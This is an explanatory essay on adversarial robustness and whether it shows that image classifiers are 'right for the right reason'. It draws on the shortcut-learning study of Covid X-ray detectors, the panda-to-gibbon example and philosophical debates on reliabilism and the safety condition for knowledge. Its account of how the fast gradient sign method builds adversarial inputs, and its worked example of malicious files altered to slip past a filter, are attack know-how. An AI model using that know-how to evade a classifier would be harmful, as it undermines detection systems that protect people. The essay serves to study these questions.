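# Adversarial robustness as a test of whether a classifier is right for the right reason

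## What it means to be right for the right reason under attack

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed set. For example, a mail filter labels messages "spam" or "not spam", and a neural network might sort chest X-rays into Covid and no Covid. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when someone deliberately changes the input. Much of the research follows from 2014 work in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that image classifiers with excellent test scores would mislabel pictures after changes too small for a person to see.

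Some researchers and philosophers have since looked beyond security and argued that if a tiny change can overturn a classifier's answer, the classifier was never right for the right reason. In their view, nobody should trust even its correct answers until it resists such changes. Critics reply that trust depends on which errors are likely, or that resistance to small changes is poor evidence of why a classifier gives its answers.

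### A Covid detector and a panda

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee followed the method used to build several published Covid detectors to see what such detectors learn. They combined 112,120 X-rays without Covid from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 408 images from an online collection that drew on journal figures and websites. All the Covid cases came from the online collection and nearly all the negatives came from the NIH, so any feature that distinguished the two sources also distinguished the labels.

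DeGrave and colleagues report that the network had an AUC of 0.992 on new X-rays from the same two sources as its training images. The AUC is the chance that the network scores a random Covid case above a random case without Covid, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the AUC fell to 0.76, so the network lost about half of its lead over guessing. Training on the Spanish images instead worked no better, with an AUC of 0.995 on Spanish X-rays and 0.70 on the others. The gap also appeared with simpler models, and when an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid.

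The researchers drew saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the output, to see what the network was using. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the diaphragm, the image borders and the laterality marker, a small sign that tells left from right. For stronger evidence, the researchers edited the images, swapping the markers between one Covid image and one image without Covid. The image without Covid went from log odds of −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one chance in a million of Covid to an even chance, with the lungs untouched. The Covid image moved the other way, from 10.00 to 4.37, still on the Covid side. Random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. This single pair of images shows that the marker can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how often the marker decides the label.

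A shortcut is a feature, like the marker, that goes with the label in the data but does not make it true. Covid detectors do not inevitably rely on such shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in one popular data set from computer scientists, but none in three sets curated by medical professionals. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a detector with a much less impressive AUC on images from its own hospital system, 0.82, but its AUC elsewhere was almost the same, at 0.79 to 0.82.

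An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that the classifier gives a wrong label. In the best-known one, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and shifted each pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The picture looks the same to a person. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints it and reports that the label was "panda" before the change and "gibbon" after it.

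The Covid detector goes wrong without any attacker. Moving to a hospital that uses a different marker may be enough to cause an error. GoogLeNet labels the panda a gibbon only because somebody computed an image to produce that mistake, and it still classifies ordinary photographs as well as ever. Testing at another hospital can therefore expose the Covid detector's fault, but testing GoogLeNet on a very large number of ordinary photographs might never expose its fault. A radiologist can also name what misled the Covid detector, whereas nobody can name anything in the perturbation added to the panda image.

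The panda picture also doesn't show what GoogLeNet was using when it classified the original photograph correctly. It may have used the black eye patches and also had a weakness. An attacker's ability to flip the answer doesn't by itself show that the classifier never learned the right thing, but Goodfellow and colleagues drew that inference. They wrote that results like these suggest such classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels, and have instead built a "Potemkin village" that works only on naturally occurring data.

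### Accuracy and robust accuracy

Write the classifier as a function f that takes an input x, a list of n numbers such as pixel values, and returns a label f(x). Let y be the true label. An attacker adds a change η to the input, so that the classifier receives x + η. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that a given test allows. In the panda case it caps the change to each pixel separately:

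max |ηᵢ| ≤ ε

Accuracy and robust accuracy are then two probabilities over inputs drawn at random from the data:

accuracy(f) = P[ f(x) = y ]

robust accuracy(f, ε) = P[ f(x + η) = y for every η within the budget ]

Robust accuracy can be far lower than ordinary accuracy but never higher, because leaving the input unchanged is always within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier, a type of network that misread only about 1% of clean images. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.25, the network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Its robust accuracy at that budget was therefore at most 10.6%, and a more thorough attack might have lowered that bound. Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs changed to raise its error as much as the budget allows, reduced the error rate under the same attack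 to 17.9%.

The definition requires choosing a distance and a budget. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), also shows attacks under other distances, including attacks that alter only a few pixels and attacks that limit the overall size of the change. The budget must be small enough that the true label doesn't change. If it were large enough to paint a gibbon over the panda, the correct answer would be "gibbon", and a robust classifier would be wrong because it would still answer "panda".

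### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the fragility with arithmetic that needs no neural network. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and chooses its label by whether the total is above or below zero:

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, every weight is 0.01, and ε is 0.1. An attacker who wants a higher score raises every input by the full 0.1. Each input then adds only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score, but all 1,000 contributions have the same sign, so the score rises by 1.0. If some weights were negative, the attacker would lower those inputs instead, so the general rule is ηᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ).

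If a coin toss instead decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.1, the contributions of +0.001 and −0.001 mostly cancel. The average shift is zero and the typical shift, the standard deviation, is √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03. For an image with a score of 0.5, the attacker can flip the label with little more than half the budget, while random changes would have to shift the score by almost 16 standard deviations. The gap widens as the number of inputs grows. With 4,000 inputs, the attacker can shift the score by 4.0, while the coin tosses typically shift it by about 0.06.

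The same thing happens with real data. The error rate of a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% under attack with a budget of 0.25. To attack a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the network's error, and the attacker takes a single step that shifts every pixel by ε in that direction. This is the fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda perturbation. Training with random noise gives little protection. Digit networks trained with noise of the same size still misread 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked digits, depending on the kind of noise.

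This arithmetic does not depend on what the inputs stand for. The 1,000 inputs could be accidents of how a hospital positions its patients, or faint but real traces of lung disease, and the attacker's shift would be 1.0 in both cases. That is hard to reconcile with the same paper's Potemkin village metaphor. If a classifier with excellent evidence can be this fragile, then fragility alone does not show that its evidence was bad.

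### Three senses of "right reason"

In the causal sense, a classifier is right for the right reason when its label comes from the feature that makes the label true. An X-ray does not show the virus, so the closest feature it can show is the infection's effect on the lungs. The Spanish collection took its labels from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive without any sign of Covid on the X-ray. A detector can still correctly label such an image "Covid", but not for the right reason in the causal sense, because the image shows neither the virus nor its effects.

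In the human sense, a classifier is right for the right reason if it uses a feature that people would use. Radiologists do not routinely judge Covid by the diaphragm or the borders of the image, so the detector that relied on them fails here too. But the human and causal senses can differ, since a network might pick up a real trace of disease that no radiologist has noticed. They also differ on the use of age. In an interview with the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, Alex DeGrave imagined a system that judges a patient to be elderly and infers a higher risk of Covid. He said the shortcut is "not wrong per se", though a physician would not expect it and could not see that the system was using it.

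A classifier is right for the right reason in the counterfactual sense if its label would still be right in relevantly similar cases, such as the same patient with another hospital's marker in the corner. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that users should trust a classifier only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. On his account, this knowledge requires both that the classifier use the right features, which is the causal sense, and that its answer stay correct when circumstances vary, which is the counterfactual sense. He makes the second requirement precise with the safety condition, which says that a known belief could not easily have been false.

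A shortcut can do quite well by the counterfactual standard. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, and these networks kept an AUC of 0.949 or better at new hospitals. If men tested positive more often than women everywhere, a Covid detector could use sex as a clue and keep part of its score at a new hospital. They therefore warn that a classifier can do well at a new hospital and still rely on shortcuts. Whether a classifier meets the standard also depends on which cases count as similar. X-rays from another hospital surely do, but much of the dispute is about whether an image that an attacker computed pixel by pixel does too.

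### Two strands of the claim

Demanding that a classifier be robust before trusting it conflates two ideas, that robustness rules out someone manipulating the output and that it ensures the classifier uses the right features. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues separate them. They call resistance to attack a security issue, and report separately that robust networks seem to have internal representations closer to human intuition. They add that this would ease some worries about trust "if this property were to be confirmed".

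Robustness is necessary against manipulation only if someone can make a harmful change within the budget and no other safeguard would stop them. Security researchers write such assumptions into a threat model, which states who may attack, what they know and what they can change. If X-rays pass straight from the scanner to the classifier and no outsider can touch the files, a fragile detector may run for years without anyone manipulating it. Robustness is sufficient only if the budget covers every change the attacker could make. A detector that withstood every change of 0.007 per pixel could still be fooled by a swapped marker, which changes a few pixels by much more. Robust accuracy is also an average over inputs. At 95%, one input in twenty is still open to attack, and an attacker who can choose the input will choose one of those.

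Robust accuracy can depend on the size of the features a classifier uses rather than on whether they are the right reasons. A detector might look at a single marker, with a value of 1 on every Covid image and 0 on every other, and use a cut-off of 0.5. A budget of 0.1 cannot move any image across the cut-off, so the detector's robust accuracy at its own hospital is 100%, even though its reason is wrong in every sense. If each of the linear classifier's 1,000 inputs is a real trace of disease, and patients score 0.5 if they have the disease and −0.5 if they do not, then its reasons are perfect in the causal sense, but its robust accuracy at the same budget is zero.

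So robustness is necessary for right reasons in the causal sense only if the budget is too small to reverse the real signs, including those spread thinly across many inputs. It is sufficient only if the budget is large enough to reverse every shortcut in the data. There is no general reason to expect that any budget meets both conditions. On a chest X-ray, for example, reversing the marker may well take a larger change than reversing the signs of disease. Patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by a change within the budget are called non-robust features, and experiments are needed to determine whether the ones that networks use are shortcuts or real signs.

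Whether robustness is necessary or sufficient depends on the sense of "right reason". In the counterfactual sense, robustness is necessary by definition if every image within the budget counts as a relevantly similar case. It is still not sufficient, because the next hospital's marker lies outside the budget. For the human sense, Goodfellow and colleagues provided an early hint in favour of robustness when they found that the weights of their digit network were "significantly more localized and interpretable" after adversarial training, but this was an impression from pictures of one network's weights. Robustness is necessary in the human sense only if the features people use would survive the attack, which depends on how well people classify images altered specifically to fool them.

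## Thought experiments: why a high success rate may not be enough

People who use a classifier do not check every answer, because then it would save them no work. A doctor who accepts the label "no Covid" needs some reason to think that this particular label is correct, and the natural reason is that the classifier is usually right. In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed a general version of this idea, reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs.

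### What a track record can justify

Vandenburgh points out that someone who believes every output of a classifier will form true beliefs at a rate equal to its accuracy in the relevant situations. This doesn't require anyone to understand how the classifier works. Durán (2023), in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, contrasts this with demands for transparency, on which believing an output is justified by knowing how the system computed it.

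Durán and Formanek introduced a computational form of the theory in 2018, during a debate about trust in computer simulations. This form adds practical safeguards, and Grote, Genin and Sullivan list four in *Reliability in Machine Learning*: formal checks and benchmark tests, robustness analysis, a history of use, and expert judgement. Robustness analysis here means testing a model under varied conditions, which may or may not include attacks. Resistance to attack can therefore strengthen the case for a classifier, but a classifier without it does not automatically fail.

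Reliabilism is less permissive than it may sound, because it requires a classifier to be accurate where people use it. A reliabilist has no more reason than anyone else to trust the Covid detector in Spain, where its performance dropped.

Even in a single setting, a test score justifies confidence only under certain conditions. Developers must draw the test inputs at random from the same population as the future inputs, and must not have used them to build or choose the classifier. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then limits the chance that a test on N inputs will mislead by δ or more:

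P( |test accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ δ ) ≤ 2e^(−2Nδ²)

With 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the limit is 2e^(−5), or about 1.3%. This is a good guarantee about average performance, but it does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker, since those are not drawn at random, and it does not describe the remaining errors. Most of the thought experiments against reliabilism rely on one of these two gaps or on successes that may not have come about in the right way.

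### A stopped clock and an unseen bus

Bertrand Russell described a person who looks at a clock that, unknown to them, stopped exactly 24 hours earlier and so happens to show the right time. Their belief about the time is true, and it is justified because clocks are usually right, but few people would say they know the time. Philosophers call examples like this Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

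Vandenburgh thinks a reliable Covid detector that partly used the space above the patient's shoulders would be closer to the Blue Bus case than to a Gettier case. In Russell's Gettier case, the character uses a good method, looking at a clock, and merely has bad luck with that clock. The detector's method itself depends on luck, since its answer varies with how the patient happened to stand.

In the Blue Bus thought experiment, a court must decide who is liable for a bus crash, and its only evidence is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. If all the companies' buses crash equally often, a court that always blamed Blue Bus would be right 80% of the time. Most people still think the court should not hold the company liable on that figure alone. The figure would have been the same if another company's bus had caused the crash.

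A classifier can be highly accurate without providing any information about who is sick. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that answers "healthy" for everyone is right 98% of the time, but its answer leaves each patient's chance of disease at 2%. A test that detects 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy is less accurate, at 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.95 = 94.9%. But a positive result raises the chance of disease from 2% to about 27%, and a negative result lowers it to about 0.2%.

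The Blue Bus case is a problem for anyone who judges classifiers by accuracy alone, but it has little to do with attacks. The bus statistics have no connection to the particular crash, whereas a classifier that is open to attack can still have a close connection to the particular patient, as the linear classifier with 1,000 real traces of disease did. The case counts against a classifier that has learned only how common each label is, and perhaps against one that relies on a shortcut.

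Vandenburgh explains the case by saying that people need knowledge before they stop inquiring or act. Yet a doctor may reasonably start treatment on an 80% chance of infection. The court's reluctance to blame Blue Bus may have more to do with fairness to the company than with a lack of justified belief. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, separate these two issues and argue that in some high-stakes uses reliability does not provide the moral justification a decision needs.

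### Roger and the hippopotamus

In a recorded 2020 talk, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys objected to reliabilism on other grounds. He imagined a man called Roger who looks at photographs and says whether they show cubes. Roger is almost always right, but occasionally he looks at a perfectly good picture of a cube and calls it a hippopotamus.

Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, quotes the definition that Humphreys was attacking, which says that a process is reliable if it produces a high proportion of accurate outputs. Roger's process meets that definition, because a few absurd mistakes among thousands of answers barely lower the proportion. But anyone who heard him say "hippopotamus" would doubt his other answers. Humphreys held that errors can be serious enough to "undermine the belief that the agent truly knows what they are talking about".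 If so, the proportion of accurate outputs cannot be all that matters. Since neural networks also make bizarre mistakes, he concluded that reliabilism is the wrong standard for them.

The argument is persuasive largely because Roger is human. People who can recognise a cube don't mistake one for a hippopotamus, so the mistake suggests that something is wrong with Roger's grasp of cubes, or with Roger more generally. We infer this from a lifetime of experience with other people. If Roger instead answered by pressing buttons, and the buttons for "cube" and "hippopotamus" were next to each other, the same mistake would be almost no evidence about whether he can recognise cubes. Nobody has comparable experience with neural networks. If a network's training treats every wrong label as equally wrong, it doesn't favour near misses, and a wild error may reveal no more about the network's correct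 answers than a mild one.

The argument also depends on what makes an error "serious". Durán's example is an Ariane 5 rocket that destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its flight, because software reused from the Ariane 4 could not fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits. That error did enormous damage, but it was an ordinary programming fault, not a bizarre one. Calling a panda a gibbon does no damage and is a fairly mild confusion. The potential for harm is a good reason to demand more reliability before acting, but it doesn't follow that a harmful error makes the other outputs less likely to be true. A reliabilist can also say that the software's good record came largely from its use on a different rocket.

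### Strange errors in medicine

Rathkopf and Heinrichs, two philosophers who build on Humphreys' example, try to say more exactly what is wrong with Roger's kind of mistake, which they call a strange error. People would either not notice the change to the input that causes a strange error or think the change irrelevant, and they would find the resulting label wildly wrong if they knew the truth. Many adversarial examples cause strange errors, but not all do, because the wrong label can be similar to the right one. Strange errors also occur without an attacker. For example, ImageNet-A is a hand-picked set of unaltered photographs that image classifiers get badly wrong.

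In their central example, an oncologist judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy, but a model with the same data classifies her as ineligible. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 past cases and the model in 990. A reliabilist who looks only at these records must side with the model. If the two err independently, the model alone is right in 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95% of cases and the oncologist alone in 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95%, so the model is right in about 84% of the cases where they disagree.

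Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that the records don't show what kinds of errors were made. People can usually ignore this gap when they judge one another, because they make the same kinds of mistakes. An oncologist has a fair idea of which scans might fool a colleague, but no idea which might fool the model, so she cannot tell when to doubt its output.

The example does not quite support the point, because eligibility is a yes-or-no question, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs concede that it is unclear whether a binary answer can be wildly wrong. Their clearer case is a system that chooses among hundreds of neurological diagnoses and labels a brain tumour "meningitis". Even there, it matters whether a doctor would notice the error. If the model made ten errors in 1,000 and all ten looked absurd to any competent doctor, their strangeness would be an advantage, since the doctor could overrule those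 ten and accept the rest. The dangerous errors are those that look absurd only to someone who already knows the diagnosis.

Strangeness can affect what a user is justified in believing about a classifier, but only indirectly, by making its errors harder to predict. A user who can predict the errors can avoid relying on the classifier where it is weak. A user who can't is missing knowledge, which could be supplied without changing any of the classifier's outputs. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, calls for a theory of artifacts in deep learning. If such a theory identified the input patterns that lead to strange errors, users could anticipate those errors even if they still looked odd. Being unlike a person is not in itself a reason to expect more mistakes, and in separate work Buckner argues that critics who call neural networks brittle and unlike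 human cognition rely on biased comparisons with people.

Humphreys suggested repairing reliabilism by limiting how strange a model's errors can be. Scientists would agree on a measure of the distance between labels, and a model would count as reliable only if no input could make it produce a label farther than some distance δ from the truth. Robust accuracy counts all wrong labels equally, so a network that mislabeled pandas as gibbons might meet Humphreys's condition and still have a robust accuracy of zero.

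Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that the limit would work. Testing can never establish that no input produces a howler. A network that made howlers on 3 inputs in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 random tests without one. The limit might also exclude a very accurate model in favour of one that makes more errors, all of them familiar, even though a familiar misdiagnosis is hardly better for a patient than a surprising one.

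### An attackable classifier as a Gettier case

Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, returns to Russell's clock with attacks in mind. He proposes that trustworthy behaviour is to a classifier's behaviour what knowledge is to belief. Suppose a neural network correctly labels a stop sign, but a small sticker would make it answer "speed limit". The correctness of its output corresponds to the truth of a belief, and the long training behind it corresponds to justification. In Hornischer's view the output is still not trustworthy, because an attacker could change it, so the network has the equivalent of a justified true belief without knowledge.

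He presents this as an analogy that needs more work, and he raises one difficulty. Long training resembles justification internal to the believer, but some philosophers try to explain Gettier cases away by requiring external justification instead, such as a suitable connection to the facts. He leaves open what the counterpart of external justification would be for a classifier.

A more basic difficulty is that the two verdicts have different sources. People agree that Russell's character doesn't know the time before they have any theory about why. Nobody has the same immediate reaction to a network that reads an ordinary stop sign correctly. People judge its output untrustworthy because they already accept that trustworthy behaviour must withstand attack, which is the principle in dispute.

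Another difference is that the stopped clock was right by coincidence, since it would have shown the same time whatever the hour. A network that classifies road signs well usually gives a different output when the sign is different. It is more like a working clock whose hands a prankster could have moved but did not. Someone who reads 8:14 from that clock at 8:14 surely knows the time, at least if there are no pranksters about. Whether they know it is less obvious if the town is full of pranksters, and philosophers use the safety condition to explain why.

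The stopped clock is a much better analogy for a classifier that relies on a shortcut than for one that only an attacker can fool. A hospital's marker on an X-ray stays the same whatever the state of the patient's lungs, so a detector that relies on it is right only when the marker and the disease happen to coincide. An error that only an attacker can produce does not show that a classifier's outputs are disconnected in this way from what it is meant to detect. Such an error can count against ordinary outputs if the attack reveals that the classifier was using the wrong feature all along, as swapping the markers did for the Covid detector, but the mere possibility of an attack does not reveal this.

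### How reliabilists reply

In Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, Vandenburgh finds a blunt version of the reliabilist position: signs that a model uses odd features are a problem only to the extent that they lead to errors in practice. The same reasoning extends to attacks. If attackers alter a share q of the inputs, then

accuracy in use = (1 − q) × ordinary accuracy + q × accuracy under attack

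If a classifier is right on 99% of ordinary inputs and wrong on every altered one, its accuracy in use depends on how often attackers alter inputs. It is 98.99% if they alter one input in 10,000, and 89.1% if they alter one in ten. A reliabilist can therefore take attacks seriously in proportion to how common they are, without treating a merely possible attack as a defect in every output.

The calculation needs a value for q, which depends on how inputs are grouped. Attacks might be rare among all the X-rays a classifier sees but common among those from people who profit from a wrong label. This is a form of the generality problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the standard objections to reliabilism. The process behind any belief can be described more broadly or more narrowly, and its success rate varies with the description. For a classifier under attack, the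 narrower description seems right when the user knows who sent the input. Beddor surveys theories that combine reliabilism with its traditional rival, evidentialism, which ties justification to the evidence a person has. On such a theory, a suspicious sender or one of Roger's howlers can count as evidence that weakens the support from a good record.

In his reply to Humphreys, Durán first separates random errors from systematic ones. If an algorithm makes a serious error once and does not repeat it under similar conditions, he treats the error as bad luck and still considers the algorithm reliable. The same error on a second run suggests a systematic fault. Adversarial examples generally cause systematic errors, because a network with fixed weights and no randomness gives the same wrong label every time it receives the same altered image.

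Durán's remedy for a systematic error depends on what failed. When conditions change, as when a face recogniser is used on people in surgical masks, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system. When the grounds for trust were mistaken, users should replace those grounds. His example is a network that was claimed to identify criminals from their faces with about 95% accuracy, with no theory of crime to support it. When a relevant check was missing, experts should review the output, as in the case of a patient who appeared to be misusing drugs because a risk-scoring system had counted her pets' prescriptions as hers.

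These remedies suit shortcuts and unfamiliar settings better than attacks. A border guard can see a surgical mask and stop relying on the face recogniser, but nobody can see the change to the panda, so a user who is supposed to suspend trust under attack may not know when to do it. Durán's broader complaint against Humphreys is still fair. Every useful algorithm will make some serious errors, and if we withdrew trust after the first, we would have very little left to rely on. We would probably also have to stop trusting the oncologist with 50 errors in 1,000 cases.

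Grote and colleagues are more cautious about computational reliabilism. A history of successful use and expert approval are good safeguards only where a field already has settled standards for using such systems, and classifiers often disrupt those standards. Judges, for instance, disagree about how much weight to give an algorithm's risk estimate. The theory was supposed to explain when to trust a classifier, but it may depend on our already knowing this.

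They also describe a proposal by the philosopher Buijsman that adds a kind of robustness to reliabilism. On his account, a process needs to be reliable only in circumstances close to the actual case, but the range of circumstances must be wide enough to rule out accidental success. This excludes the stopped clock, which would have been wrong at almost any nearby time. It does not necessarily exclude an attackable classifier, even if "nearby" means close in pixel values. In the linear example, an attacker could easily flip the label, but random changes almost never would. Nearly every image around the original therefore gets the right label, and a reliabilist, who requires only a high proportion of correct labels, can accept the classifier. Those who demand robustness need to explain why the rare misclassified images should count against the original answer when nobody has produced such an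 image.

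## Knowledge and nearby error: does a possible attack matter if it is unlikely?

A student who guesses the right answer in an exam doesn't know it, because the guess could easily have been wrong. Critics of a classifier that an attacker could fool can say the same about its correct labels. Whether they are right depends on what "easily" means. Vandenburgh argues that an attack nobody is likely to make doesn't show that a label could easily have been wrong.

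### Safety, sensitivity and relevant alternatives

Philosophers make "easily" more precise by comparing possible worlds, or ways things could have been. A world in which you left home a minute later is close to the actual one, while one in which an enemy has spent years planning to deceive you is, for most people, far away. The safety condition counts only errors in close worlds, so an error in a far-away world does not prevent knowledge.

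The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares three versions of the condition. Ernest Sosa requires that if the person were to believe the claim, it would be true. Timothy Williamson requires that the person could not easily have been wrong in a similar case, and he allows no error in any close world. Duncan Pritchard is more lenient, requiring that a belief formed in the same way be true in all the closest worlds but only in most of the others nearby. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock fails all three tests, because they would have been wrong had they looked a minute earlier.

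Williamson and Pritchard also count errors about other claims that the person reaches by the same method. In the encyclopedia's example, Pat draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them, first that oranges are fruits and then that America is a province of Australia. The belief about oranges could hardly have been false, but Pat doesn't know it from the card, because the same method also produced the false belief about America. Anyone who believes whatever a classifier outputs is in a similar position, so a correct label on one image can be unsafe because the classifier could easily have mislabelled another.

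Robert Nozick's older condition for knowledge is that the belief be sensitive, meaning that the person would not have held it had it been false. Suppose a filter labels a file "harmless" and the user believes it. If the file had not been harmless, it would probably have been an ordinary malicious file, which the filter would have caught, so the user's belief is sensitive. The user may also believe that the file is not a malicious one in disguise. This second belief is not sensitive, because a disguised file would have fooled the filter and the user would still have held the belief. On Nozick's account, the user can therefore know that the file is harmless without knowing that it isn't a disguised malicious file, even though the second claim follows from the first.

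Nozick accepted results of this kind, but most philosophers find them hard to believe. The safety condition avoids them, because both beliefs are safe if disguised files exist only in far-away worlds. But safety is not always easier to meet than sensitivity. Goldman imagined a woman whose unreliable thermometer happens to show her temperature correctly. In the nearest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. It is still unsafe, because in another close world she reads the thermometer and gets a wrong answer.

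A third approach says that people know something if they can rule out the relevant alternatives to it. Fred Dretske's example from 1970 is a zoo visitor who sees a zebra but could not tell it from a cleverly painted mule. Zoos don't normally paint mules, so the visitor can know that the animal is a zebra without ruling that out. A safety theorist can agree, because the painted mules are in far-away worlds. Under all three approaches, some possible errors don't prevent knowledge, but robust accuracy counts any error within the budget against the classifier, however unlikely anyone is to cause it.

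### Vandenburgh's argument

Vandenburgh's case against a general demand for adversarial robustness has four premises:

1. Users should trust a classifier only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.
2. Knowledge requires safe belief.
3. Only errors in nearby worlds make a belief unsafe.
4. Attacks are usually far away from the circumstances in which people use a classifier.

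He concludes that a classifier can meet the safety condition even if an attacker could fool it, as long as an attack is unlikely enough where people use it.

Vandenburgh supports the fourth premise by pointing out that human judgement is not robust to adversaries either. A skilled liar can deceive a careful listener, and someone with enough motivation could paint mules or put up fake barns, yet we don't conclude that nobody learns anything by listening or looking. Experiments on human perception have since tested how far the comparison holds for altered images, but his point doesn't depend on their results.

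The fake barns come from a thought experiment that Goldman published in 1976. A man drives through an area full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like real barns from the road. By chance he looks at one of the few real barns and believes that it is a barn. His eyesight is good and his belief is true, but many philosophers deny that he knows, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. With the same eyesight, he would know on an ordinary road, where there are no fakes.

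The same can happen to a classifier without any attacker. Vandenburgh imagines a detector that distinguishes Covid patients from healthy ones but mistakes SARS for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, this weakness doesn't matter. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even the detector's correct Covid labels are unsafe, because the patient could easily have been someone with SARS, and the label would have been the same. Attackers can create the same problem by making altered inputs common. Users then can't know from the label alone what an input is, even when it is genuine. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* extends the comparison to fabricated video.

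Vandenburgh concedes that for some classifiers an attack is always a nearby possibility. Nobody can secure social media posts before they reach a classifier. People who want to avoid facial recognition and people who run bots have good reasons to keep improving their attacks. He accepts that classifiers in such settings may need general adversarial robustness. In other settings, he says, keeping attackers out of the system can provide the same protection.

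The four premises show that safety does not require robustness. But safety is only one necessary condition for trust, so they do not quite show that trust never requires robustness. Someone could accept all four and still hold that trust requires something more, such as an ability to check the output.

In *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, Vandenburgh disputes the second premise, arguing that the ordinary safety condition is not necessary for knowledge. He adapts a case from Juan Comesaña in which Andy is holding a party and doesn't want John to come. Andy has asked Judy to tell him if she gives John the address, so that he can move the party. John introduces himself to Judy as Jack, and she gives him the address. John seems to know where the party is, since someone reliable told him. But he could easily have used his real name, and then Andy would have moved the party and John's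 belief would have been false.

Under Vandenburgh's replacement, causal safety, a possible fault in the connection between the evidence and the fact undermines knowledge only if it is likely or has actually occurred. People rarely move parties after announcing them, and Andy didn't move his, so John knows where the party is. Unlikely attacks don't undermine knowledge on this version either, as long as nobody has attacked the input in question. The case against a general demand for robustness therefore doesn't need the second premise in its original form.

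### Close in pixels, far away in the world

An obvious reply to the fourth premise is that attacks are close by design. The panda image changed by only 0.007 per pixel. If the nearby worlds are those within some distance of the actual one,

d(w, w′) < ε

then the formula looks very much like a perturbation budget, and it is tempting to measure the distance between two worlds by the distance between their images.

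Vandenburgh gives two examples of why this fails. In the first, a patient stands a few centimetres to one side during an X-ray. This could very easily happen, but it shifts the whole image, so the pixels no longer line up. Where a sharp edge has moved, a pixel can go from black to white, a change of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is over 140 times the change to any pixel in the panda image.

In the second example, the classifier receives the same image in two worlds. In one, it is a genuine X-ray of a Covid patient. In the other, the patient doesn't have Covid, but someone has hacked the hospital's records and altered the X-ray to match the first exactly. The distance between the images is zero, but much would have to change to get from one world to the other. A small pixel budget therefore leaves out some very close worlds and includes some distant ones.

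This is a good reason not to read robust accuracy as a measure of safety, but it doesn't establish that attacks are remote possibilities. How remote an attack is depends on how easily somebody could have come to change the input, not on the size of the change. An attack on an X-ray that goes straight from the scanner to the classifier would require an intruder with a motive. When a user uploads a photograph hoping for a wrong label, almost nothing would have to be different for an attack to occur.

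### A file filter in different surroundings

Suppose a filter labels files "harmless" or "malicious". It labels 99% of harmless files correctly. The same filter mislabels 5% of ordinary malicious files and 90% of malicious files that someone has altered to fool it.

| Files received | Harmless files passed | Malicious files passed | "Harmless" label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 harmless, 100 malicious, none altered | 9,801 | 5 | 99.95% |
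| 9,900 harmless, 100 malicious, half of the malicious altered | 9,801 | 47.5 | 99.5% |
| 8,000 harmless, 2,000 malicious, all of the malicious altered | 7,920 | 1,800 | 81.5% |

In the second row, for example, 45 of the 50 altered files pass (90%), as do an average of 2.5 of the other 50 (5%). The label is right for 9,801 of the 9,848.5 files that pass. In the third row, the errors come mainly from the alterations rather than the larger number of malicious files. If nobody had altered those files, only 100 would have passed and the label would have been right 98.8% of the time.

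Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is nearby if its probability, given the classifier's output, is above some threshold, which he doesn't specify. With a threshold of 1%, users in the first two rows can know that a file is harmless, but users in the third cannot. An engineer who tested the filter against altered files would find the same 90% failure rate in all three cases and could not tell from it which users to warn.

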